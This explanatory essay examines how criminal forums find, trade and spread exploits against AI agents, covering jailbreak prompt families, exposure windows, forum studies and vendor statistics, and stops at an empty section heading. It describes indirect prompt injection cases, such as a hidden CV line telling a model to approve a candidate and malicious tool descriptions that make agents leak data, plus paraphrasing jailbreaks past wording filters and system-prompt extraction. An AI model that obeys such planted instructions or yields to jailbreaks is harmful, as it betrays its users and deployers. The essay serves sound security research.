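# How criminal communities find, trade and spread exploits against deployed AI agents

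## What is traded, and how the time to a fix is counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, run code, send messages or make payments for the person or company using it. Criminals are interested in agents because they can use one to help commit a crime or turn somebody else's agent against its owner. Either way, they usually need a trick or access that the agent's makers did not mean them to have. People post, swap and sell both on underground forums, which are online boards and chat channels for cybercrime. An exploit is a working method of abusing a flaw in ordinary software or in an AI system.

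The damage an exploit does depends a good deal on how long it circulates before a fix protects the systems in use. This interval, called the exposure window, is hard to measure, partly because several quite different goods go by the same name and partly because hardly anyone records the right dates.

### Why an agent can be hijacked

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that, beyond answering, takes in material from its environment, keeps track of earlier turns, plans a series of actions, and changes things through tools or messages to other agents. The agent runs in a loop. It observes, decides and acts, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it, then starts again with whatever the last action returned. It therefore keeps taking in new text, such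 as web pages, emails and program output.

All of it goes into the same input as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model processes that input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

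A similar attack, SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. The fix was to send the database its commands and the visitor's input separately, so that it never runs the input as commands. A language model has no such separation between instructions and input.

Developers mark which parts of a model's input come from the user and which from a tool, but these markers influence the model without reliably controlling how it treats the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained probes (simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity) to tell which marker a passage carried. Because the words never changed, the probes could only pick up the effect of the markers. Writing style changed the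 same internal features as the markers did, and it overrode the markers when the two disagreed. The model therefore represents text that merely sounds like the user as the user's, with the user's authority.

### Where indirect prompt injection comes from

Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself.

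At first the difference hardly mattered in practice, because the attacker and the user were nearly always the same person, trying things out on his own chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that a third party places in content an application is likely to retrieve, so that the attacker never uses the application directly. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where invisible text on an open web page could steer the assistant, and on code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. It also pointed out that the attack takes little technical skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model, which matters for any market in such attacks.

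Exploits can do more harm when the target is an agent. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an innocent user can trigger an attack just by asking for the wrong page, that an agent's tools extend the damage well beyond a bad answer, and that one attacker can seed many pages and catch many agents.

### Four goods, four kinds of repair

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victims are the people he goes on to defraud or harass and the provider whose rules he breaks. The provider of a hosted chatbot can retrain the model or add filters, and the change reaches every user at once, which fits complaints on forums that jailbreaks now last a week or less. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, however, and the provider cannot recall the copies, so a jailbreak that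 works on one keeps working. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes such models as "frozen in time".

**Injection attacks on other people's agents.** The victim is the agent's user, the company that deployed it, or the customers whose data it can reach. Several parties share responsibility for repair. The model's maker can train it to give less weight to instructions in retrieved material, the application's developer can restrict what the agent may do, and whoever hosts the poisoned page can take it down. None of these is a patch in the usual sense. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully cure prompt injection, and he advises limiting the damage with conventional safeguards outside the model. He also passes on the rule that a model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that reads mail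 from strangers would then have no access to a payment tool, so an injection might still succeed but could do little.

**Stolen access** is the use of a paid account or an API key (the code that identifies a program to the provider) without the owner's consent. The owner gets the bill. There is no flaw in the model to fix, and the owner or the provider can quickly cancel the key, so most of the time to a fix is spent noticing the theft. Some cheap accounts on forums may not be stolen, because sellers may be passing on accounts they paid for. Other sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

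**Malicious plug-ins.** A plug-in is an add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions. Plug-ins include "skills" and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and remote services. The victim is the person who installs a malicious one. According to Chu, an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and instructions hidden in a tool's description can make the agent leak data unnoticed. These instructions are also an injection, but the victim has installed them and they stay in place. A marketplace can delist the plug-in, but installed copies remain until their owners remove them, and any password or key the plug-in had access to also needs changing.

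Hughes and colleagues found heavy demand for "skills" on criminal forums in 2026. The people asking probably want these plug-ins for their own agents, so the demand is weak evidence of a trade in poisoned ones.

### Crime with AI and attacks on AI

Writing on this subject often confuses crime committed with AI and attacks on AI agents. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his emails is using AI to commit a crime, whereas someone who attacks an AI agent is targeting somebody else's system. Researchers mostly study the two separately. Chu, who surveys 116 papers on the security of agents, leaves out human misuse of AI because it has its own literature.

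Most evidence about markets belongs to that other literature. Hughes and colleagues saw no practical exploitation of other people's AI on the forums, apart from some minor talk of badly built websites. They suggest this may be because few businesses had yet managed to hand whole processes over to agents, which left little to attack. If they are right, exploitation could increase as more businesses adopt agents. Jailbreaks are hard to classify because they defeat a model's safeguards but mostly serve people who want to use the model. A rise in adverts for jailbreaks is therefore very weak evidence of how many agents have been hijacked.

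### The dates behind an exposure window

The exposure window runs from an exploit's first circulation among attackers until a fix protects the deployed systems. Five dates either define this window or could be used to define it differently. Suppose an injection works against an email assistant with 1,000 business customers. The maker runs the assistant on its own servers for 700 of them, and the other 300 have installed it on their own machines.

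| Date | What happens in the invented case | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds that the method works | 0 |
| First circulation | He posts it in a closed chat channel | 10 |
| Provider's awareness | A researcher sees the post and tells the maker | 38 |
| Fix | The maker repairs its own servers and releases an update | 45 |
| Full deployment | The last customers install the update | 135 |

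The same case gives five correct figures, depending on which events mark the start and end of the count. The maker can say it fixed the problem within 7 days of hearing about it. If a public catalogue listed the exploit on day 43, an analyst using that catalogue would count 2 days to the fix. The fix was released 35 days after the exploit first circulated. The exposure window is 135 − 10 = 125 days, or 135 days if counted from discovery.

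Even 125 days describes only the slowest customers. Say that half of the 300 updated on day 75 and the rest on day 135. Then 700 customers were exposed for 35 days, 150 for 65 days and 150 for 125 days, so the average is

0.70 × 35 + 0.15 × 65 + 0.15 × 125 = 53 days.

A single customer who never updates would keep the window open indefinitely, so it helps to know the share of systems protected by a given day. Here, that share is 70% at 35 days after first circulation and 85% at 65 days.

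The clock starts when a method begins to circulate, because circulation tends to leave a trace, whereas outsiders usually can't date what one person privately knew. The drawback is that this leaves out those first ten days, when the finder may well have used the method himself. Circulation also marks the point at which secrecy loses much of its value. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, says that this silence is effectively pointless once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, and that everyone involved should be ready to publish whatever advice they have.

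For the end of the interval, CERT/CC's *Deployment* says that the process "isn't over until the fix is deployed". A company that runs its own service can often repair it directly, but installed software stays unrepaired until its users install the update, and some never hear of it or decide against it.

Real records rarely allow the full calculation, even for ordinary software. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered public data on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, nearly all of them listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They could date the disclosure of 98% of the flaws but a fix for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date on which the vendor learned of any of them. Most of the exploitation dates were simply the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so exploitation had begun earlier by an unknown amount. After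 they excluded bulk listings and pairs of dates they could not put in order, 59 flaws remained with a recorded fix later than the recorded exploitation. The median gap was 7.6 days.

The 7.6 figure mostly measures the time from a catalogue entry to a software distributor's update, so I would not rely on it, and the paper doesn't either.

The median was 39.5 days in an earlier run of the same study. One data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting that error alone lowered the median to 10.6 days.

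The time to a fix is also hard to count for AI exploits because it is often unclear what counts as the same exploit. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Suppose the maker in the invented case had blocked only one wording on day 45, and a reworded version worked on day 52. Counting by wording would give one closed window and another just opening, while counting by underlying weakness would give a single window, still open. Both methods are defensible, but their figures are not comparable.

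### What each kind of evidence can see

Researchers who track jailbreak prompts across websites and chat groups can date a prompt's first public appearance and follow its copies, but they can't see what its author did with it in private. Forum archives show what people ask for, offer and complain about. They are weaker evidence of whether the goods work, and archives of open forums leave out invitation-only groups, where more capable criminals may do business.

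A researcher who pays for a criminal AI service, meaning a chatbot or tool sold for illegal use and usually built on someone else's model, can test what it does on the day of purchase but learns little about how many other customers it has. Researchers can also crawl the web for planted instructions, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) did across 1.2 billion web addresses. A crawl can show that a page carried an instruction, but not that an agent ever visited the page and followed it, and it doesn't cover private email.

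Incident reports come closest to showing actual harm, but the victims, providers and security companies who write them choose what to publish. The security companies also sell protection against the threat they describe, and Hughes and colleagues see a clear incentive for them to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

In competitions such as the large public one behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), people attack agents under controlled conditions, and the organiser can log every attempt and the time of the first success. Forum archives do not provide such precise dates. However, the attacks contestants achieve for a prize may be a poor guide to what fraudsters will bother with when older, simpler tricks already earn them money.

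## How jailbreak prompts are found, improved and copied

Jailbreaks are the easiest of these goods to trace because people often post the full text publicly. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. The models they tested are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the copying habits they documented may be less dated.

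### Collecting the prompts

The prompts came from 14 sources: three boards on Reddit, six servers on Discord (a chat platform where people join communities by invitation link), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. In most cases, a prompt counted as a jailbreak if users of the platform had tagged it as one. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

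For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted only general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning texts to which a user can attach any forbidden request. They filtered 2,674 entries from Shen's public dataset by hand and with keyword searches, and kept about 900. In a single sweep, they removed 1,036 entries from the website FlowGPT because they were long role-play scenarios meant to produce explicit content. Their starting count is higher than the 1,405 in Shen's original paper, so the proportion they kept can't be applied directly to that figure.

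The relabelling casts some doubt on one of the best-known findings. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied 62% to 100% of the jailbreaks each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a model as a ready-made service, while the older platforms became places to promote them. Some of the shift may instead reflect growth in erotic role-play on one popular website, which has little to do with fraud or malware.

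### Families of prompts

The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks, nearly a million in all, to see which prompts descended from which. For each pair they calculated an edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5, then used an algorithm to group the prompts into 131 clusters, or families, with many links inside each cluster and few between clusters.

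Most families of jailbreak prompts were short-lived. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted an average of 42 days, reaching two sources and involving two accounts. The eleven largest families averaged 208 days, seven sources and 24 accounts.

The oldest of the large families first appeared on a Reddit board on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other boards and on Discord a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The comments suggest that the delay was deliberate, since members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case someone noticed. A provider that watched only Reddit would have dated the start of that exposure window almost five months too late.

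Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, which looks like the work of amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept refining and reposting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If those prompts were all distinct, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account shared 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. An account isn't necessarily a person, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone.

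### How well the copied prompts worked

For the test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven large families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, such as fraud, malware and hate speech, and reviewed the questions by hand. They then put each question to the models five times with each prompt:

13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 families × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples.

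The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and three smaller open-weight models (ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna). An attempt counted as successful only if the model answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms.

On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 0.685, and the best prompt reached 0.998. Five prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 average doesn't measure the effect of the jailbreaks alone, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. It answered nearly every question about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and slightly fewer with one because some of the prompts confused it. The effect was clearer on fraud questions, where the success rate rose from 0.007 without a jailbreak to 0.632 with one.

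A prompt's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the small families, and these averaged 0.644, only 0.04 below the popular ones. Sixteen of them scored above 0.95. A gap that small can hardly explain why some families reached 24 accounts and others two, although the researchers suggest that prompts spread because they work. Luck and early visibility probably played a large part.

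The oldest of the five strongest prompts had stayed online for more than 240 days. That is how long people kept the text in circulation, not how long the prompt kept working. The 0.95 success rate comes from model versions from March 2023.

A separate test of three dated versions of GPT-3.5 comes closer to an exposure window:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, large families | Best prompt |
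|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| June 2023 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| November 2023 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

OpenAI evidently changed something between 13 June and 6 November. For the family of prompts that surfaced on 8 January, the fix therefore came between 156 and 302 days after they first circulated, at least for this model. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak, so it was probably detecting the wording. Light paraphrasing raised the best prompt's success rate from 0.477 back up to 0.857, usually within a few attempts. Most of these prompts no longer worked as originally worded, but the underlying weakness could still be exploited.

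### Tracking prompts across time and models

Piet and colleagues used the 2023 material to measure how fast jailbreaks change. They trained a detector, a smaller model that flags jailbreaks, on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They concluded that general-purpose jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining each week on its own labels.

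That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to simulate which prompts people might have chosen, without observing any actual choices. Some simulated users pick prompts in proportion to their net votes, so a prompt with 60 of 100 net votes has a 60% chance of being picked. Others pick whichever prompt is gaining votes fastest. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, so a sample drawn mostly from it will change slowly whatever attackers are doing elsewhere.

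There is other evidence against a rapid arms race. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary chatbot conversations on many measures of complexity. The jailbreaks were not significantly more complex, even in specialist communities, and this held over time. This can be consistent with the 2023 data, in which jailbreaks were 50% longer than other shared prompts and tended to get longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, because length is only one measure of complexity. Longer prompts were not reliably more successful in Shen's tests, so people may have been adding text without adding much ingenuity.

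The figures for current models come from 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, a June 2026 post that also promotes the company's own scanner. 0DIN says its staff ran a catalogue of known jailbreaks against successive Claude models from Anthropic and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall from 130 to 91 suggests that old jailbreaks gradually stop working, though many still work after a new release. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before the testing was over.

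### What a copied text can't reveal

This kind of tracking is good evidence of copying. If a long text appears on Reddit in January and nearly the same text appears on a website in February, one almost certainly derives from the other or both derive from a third. Tracking is weaker evidence of lineage. The earliest public copy may have come from a private channel, and a thorough rewrite or a translation isn't grouped with its original because the characters no longer match. Persistence figures, such as the 240 days, measure how long the text lasted.

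None of this shows who used a prompt or for what crime. The archive would look the same whether a copied prompt ended up with a fraudster, a bored teenager or a graduate student running tests. GPT-4 wrote the questions about fraud and malware in the 107,250 samples, so they show only what a criminal could have asked in 2023. Piet and colleagues point out that studying the providers' own traffic would be the most accurate method, but that privacy restrictions prevent outsiders from doing so.

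### Who finds them first

Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals seldom invent anything technical. Drawing on earlier research into the economics of cybercrime, they say that the underground lacks the money, research skills and organisation to produce new classes of exploit, which mostly come from academics, security companies and government agencies. Criminals are good at adapting mature technology and finding a business model for it. There is some support for this on the forums, where the apparent makers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot conceded that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that the real innovation may be happening in communities of AI enthusiasts, outside the traditional cybercrime scene.

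The argument about resources applies better to ordinary software exploits than to jailbreaks. Finding a new flaw in a web browser can take an expert months, while a jailbreak may need only plain language and patience. In the user study behind *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), even inexperienced participants built working jailbreaks, and the researchers identified some patterns that nobody had described before. A criminal would not have needed research funding to do the same.

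Criminals are a small share of the people who look for jailbreaks. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 in-depth interviews with people from a wide range of jobs and settings who attacked language models when formal testing teams barely existed. The paper reports that people publicly demonstrated flaws within hours of each major company releasing a new model. A criminal who wants to find a jailbreak first has to beat all these people, and has little reason to try when they publish their results for free.

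Academic researchers have written programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Shen and colleagues observe that these programs often start from prompts that ordinary users had already posted. Paid testers and contestants also supply jailbreak prompts.

The evidence suggests that criminals are rarely the first to publish a jailbreak. It is harder to tell how often they are the first to find one, because someone who makes money from an undisclosed jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it off open forums.

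### Claims made within a day of a release

Some criminals claim to have been the first to find a jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. The next day, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum said he had extracted Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and had used weaknesses in it to get around the restrictions on security topics. ZeroFox, a company that sells monitoring of such forums, describes this post and several others in its *Flash Report*, published that month.

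| What ZeroFox's researchers observed | What only the poster or seller claims |
|---|---|
| A forum post of 10 June with a demonstration, a file and explanatory notes | That he extracted the system prompt himself, and that the file defeats Fable 5's restrictions |
| A Telegram post of 8 June from someone claiming jailbreaks for nearly all major models, with no prices | That the jailbreaks exist and work |
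| A forum user's remark that Telegram channels and bots sell cheap jailbreak prompts | That these sales take place and that the prices are low |

The researchers found Telegram offers for older Claude models but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. They report no purchases, tests or buyers, and ZeroFox notes at the end of the report that it can't always verify its information independently. ZeroFox nevertheless considers it "almost certain" that such people will keep looking for weaknesses in these models to use in attacks. That may well be true, but the posts are weak evidence for it. They show only that people were advertising jailbreaks and that at least one person wanted credit for jailbreaking a model quickly.

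Another reason to doubt the claim to have been first is that a well-known hobbyist who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also said he had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. He published what he said was its system prompt, and SecurityWeek reported that he claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The man on the forum may have worked independently or repackaged what Pliny had published, and ZeroFox's account doesn't rule out either.

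Extracting a system prompt is not very difficult. Pliny did it again in November, a little over two hours after the release of Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). His file was 953,659 characters long. Anthropic had published a version of 31,881 characters the same day, so a seller could show a buyer some genuine text without having broken into anything. Even the full text doesn't show that whoever has it can make the model do what it would otherwise refuse.

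Sources also disagree about which discovery prompted the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend both models. 0DIN attributes the controls to Pliny's widely shared jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic is in a better position to know, but it also has an interest in calling the bypass minor, which it does because weaker models could do the same things. It accepted that the Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards but denied that Pliny's post showed one.

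## What criminal forums say about jailbreaks and agents

A single post shows little about what criminals generally do with AI, so researchers go through thousands. Academics, who mostly read the posts, found plenty of interest in jailbreaks and almost none in hijacking other people's agents. Security companies, which mostly count posts, report rapid growth in talk about both, and one has found sellers advertising tools for indirect prompt injection.

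### The Cambridge archive

The largest academic study, by Hughes and colleagues, draws on CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread (an opening post and its replies) with a match. That gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, but only 97,895 had started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly nine in ten were older than ChatGPT, which suggests that the keyword search picked up many irrelevant threads.

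The 97,895 threads were too many to read closely, so the researchers took three samples. The first had 300 threads drawn at random across forums and dates, and the second had 300 spread across the topics that a clustering program had found. The third had 2,603 threads that a small language model picked because they seemed to concern "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it) or hacking done the same way. Two researchers sorted all 3,203 threads into themes, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

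About a fifth of the threads the language model selected were irrelevant, and almost all of its finer labels were wrong. It also tended to select long, detailed threads about coding with AI, and missed many other uses that appeared in the random samples. Hughes and colleagues write that its selections would have been "wholly misleading" on their own.

This problem is worse in their update, which extends the collection to 175,290 threads and to 10 July 2026. They read 575 of those threads, 548 of which the model had picked. The findings for 2026 are therefore less reliable than those for earlier years.

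Chatbots built for crime did badly throughout. Developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024, and the press and security companies covered them heavily. Forum members mainly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Many who tried the chatbots did not find them particularly useful, and the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned a skill or built a working tool with one. Discussion of the chatbots declined from early 2024, and people turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead.

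Much of what forum members did with AI probably needed no jailbreak. They filled websites with cheap articles, wrote e-books to sell and fixed bugs in ordinary programs. Coding help mostly benefited people who could already code. From January 2026, Claude spread through the forums as a coding assistant, much as it did in legitimate companies. Members often announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

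Forum members rarely discussed agents before 2026. Since then, they have mainly discussed using agents for tedious administrative work and for running bots, and demand for skills has grown. Members who mentioned attacks on companies' chatbots were repeating news stories rather than describing their own attacks.

The nearest thing to an attack was an effort to get chatbots to recommend particular businesses. One member claimed to own over 30% of the sources that a chatbot used on his subject, although this had brought him no extra visitors. Indirect prompt injection also involves planting material where an AI system will fetch it, but he wanted publicity and wasn't trying to give the system instructions.

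### How long a jailbreak lasts

After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a week or a few days. The methods they shared in 2026 were increasingly elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI companies' countermeasures were fairly successful. Some people gave up on hosted models and shared old jailbreaks for open-weight ones, but these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave worse results.

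People can pass a prompt around long after it stops working, so the 240 days that one 2023 prompt stayed online are not a fair comparison. *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* (Stevens) describes a forum post that has advertised a free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023, though the jailbreak may have been useless for most of that time.

A fairer comparison is with the tests on dated versions of GPT-3.5, in which OpenAI took at least 156 days to deal with a family of openly circulating prompts. If a week is now typical, providers have become much faster. However, the one-week figure comes from complaints rather than tests, and people have less reason to post while a jailbreak still works.

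Some jailbreaks also seem to last longer than a week, since 0DIN found 91 in its catalogue that worked on Opus 4.8. The forum figure probably applies to jailbreaks that spread widely enough for a provider to notice.

### Whether safeguards raise costs

Hughes and colleagues criticize the AI industry but conclude that its safeguards help even when people can get round them. They argue that someone who needs a single answer can spend an evening looking for a jailbreak, but a business that relies on thousands of answers a day has to replace its jailbreak every time it fails. Many of the schemes on these forums earn very little per victim or page, so a modest extra cost can stop them from growing, although it won't deter a motivated attacker.

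They compare this to earlier "whack-a-mole" campaigns against cybercrime. For example, when police close services that knock websites offline for a fee, new ones appear, but the closures still make the business more expensive to run.

Their most concrete evidence is a price from 2023, when a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. If every image generator had produced them on request, he would have had few customers. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of such services over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. The measure would be very rough, because prices also depend on competition and computing costs, but few other proposals in this field would produce a number that outsiders could check.

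The argument covers only requests that a model would refuse. It also depends on open-weight models remaining noticeably worse or more awkward to use, which may be changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports findings from Bitsight, a threat intelligence vendor, on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models rose sharply, and members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards ranked the models by how readily they complied. People can run these models on rented servers, so they no longer need expensive hardware at home.

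One reseller offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. If the reseller delivers what he advertises, criminals can use an unrestricted model for almost nothing. Hosted models would then have only their higher quality to attract criminals, and if that advantage disappears, safeguards on hosted models will add much less to a criminal's costs.

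### What members of vetted forums said

The Cambridge sample covers only forums that anyone can join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a monitoring company that employs Paquette. Their sample contains 163 threads on 21 forums between January and July 2025, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, two of the vetted forums.

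The researchers used Flare's search tool to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads. They reviewed a summary of each and discarded almost 99%, including threads about sexual images, supposedly profitable crypto trading and long lists of free software. The remaining 163 are a selection of the more serious discussions, so they can't show how common such discussions are.

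Jailbreaking accounted for 12.8% of all theme occurrences. People swapped prompts, debated which models were easiest to jailbreak and posted academic papers on new methods. DeepSeek had a reputation for being compliant and Claude for being difficult.

In May 2025, a member of the criminal forum Exploit offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another member, who was unsure of the details, replied that one would be hard to get because the developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. At least one person on the forum therefore thought of a bug bounty as competition.

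Members here doubted criminal chatbots as much as members of the open forums did. They mentioned 27 such products across 50 threads, but only six more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Some worried that a criminal service might be a police trap or might steal whatever its users had stolen. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still in a stage of experimental curiosity.

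The similarity makes it less likely that the Cambridge team missed a flourishing trade just because it looked at open forums. But the researchers acknowledge that some contributors may have been security analysts posing as criminals, and that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. The data also stop in July 2025, well before the companies' most striking reports.

Another academic study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), sorted discussions of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread by stage of the fraud. AI came up mostly in discussions about acquiring tools and abilities. The stages of carrying out a fraud and getting the money out together had only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000, and AI first appeared in them 18 and 27 months, respectively, after ChatGPT's release. This fits the view that criminals talk about AI more than they use it, though they may also be more discreet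 about a fraud in progress than about their software.

### What the companies counted

Counts from three companies have attracted attention. Bitsight's are in Pogorelec's article. Flashpoint, which sells access to similar monitoring, published its own. Cynthia Kaiser, who runs ransomware research at Halcyon and used to be a deputy cyber director at the FBI, gave Halcyon's in a June 2026 talk. Muncaster (2026) reported them in *Infosecurity Europe*.

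| Company | Where it looked | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 16 underground forums | Mentions of agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP | Up 67%, February to August 2026 |
| Bitsight | The same forums | Talk about jailbreaking | Up by about three quarters |
| Bitsight | The same forums | Mentions of branded criminal chatbots | Down 8.7% |
| Flashpoint | Forums and chat services | Discussions of AI and crime | From 362,000 to over 6 million, November to December 2025 |
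| Halcyon | 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums, 5 markets | Posts mentioning AI crime tools | From 38 to 1,486, December to February |

Bitsight's figures are the most informative because its researchers also counted other subjects. Discussion of AI overall grew by 45%, so jailbreaks and agents made up a growing share of it. Mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and of ransomware by 49%, partly because of police action and moves to closed channels. Jailbreaking was the biggest AI topic on these forums, and branded chatbots were becoming less prominent, as in the Cambridge study.

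The 67% is much harder to interpret. Bitsight gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 30 mentions to 50 or from 3,000 to 5,000. The category also combines agents, MCP and injection. If mentions of agents and MCP rose from 290 in February to 490 in August, and mentions of injection rose from 10 to 11, the total would rise by 67% even though talk about injection had barely changed. People who use agents for their own work, criminal or otherwise, could have produced the whole increase.

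Flashpoint's figure is the largest and the least clear. The number of discussions rose about sixteenfold in a month, which seems too fast to reflect a change in criminals' habits. A new data source, a broader search term or a few automated accounts could each produce such a rise.

Flashpoint's totals also don't match. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* reports that Flashpoint counted over 1.5 billion discussions in all of 2025, but twelve months at the December peak would total only about 72 million. The two figures must measure different things.

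Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 million a month, which is nearly 40% below December. The company still describes the threat as mature and says that criminals have moved to private systems where outsiders can't see them. That reasoning would justify buying monitoring whether public discussion rises, because the danger is growing, or falls, because it has become hidden. The report also mentions heavy spamming on Telegram and similar channels, so many of the 22 million posts may be repeats of the same adverts.

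The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026) misreports the 1,500% rise in discussions as a 1,500% surge in AI-enabled crime. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Halcyon's percentage increase is even larger, at 3,810%, but that is only 1,448 extra posts across 102 channels, forums and markets, or about 14 each. A single seller could account for many of them, since Kaiser also described sellers who use Telegram bots to distribute goods and advertise on several platforms at once in case one closes. For December, Halcyon counted 38 posts and Flashpoint counted six million discussions, so their definitions are too different for either number to confirm the other.

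### Injection tools for sale

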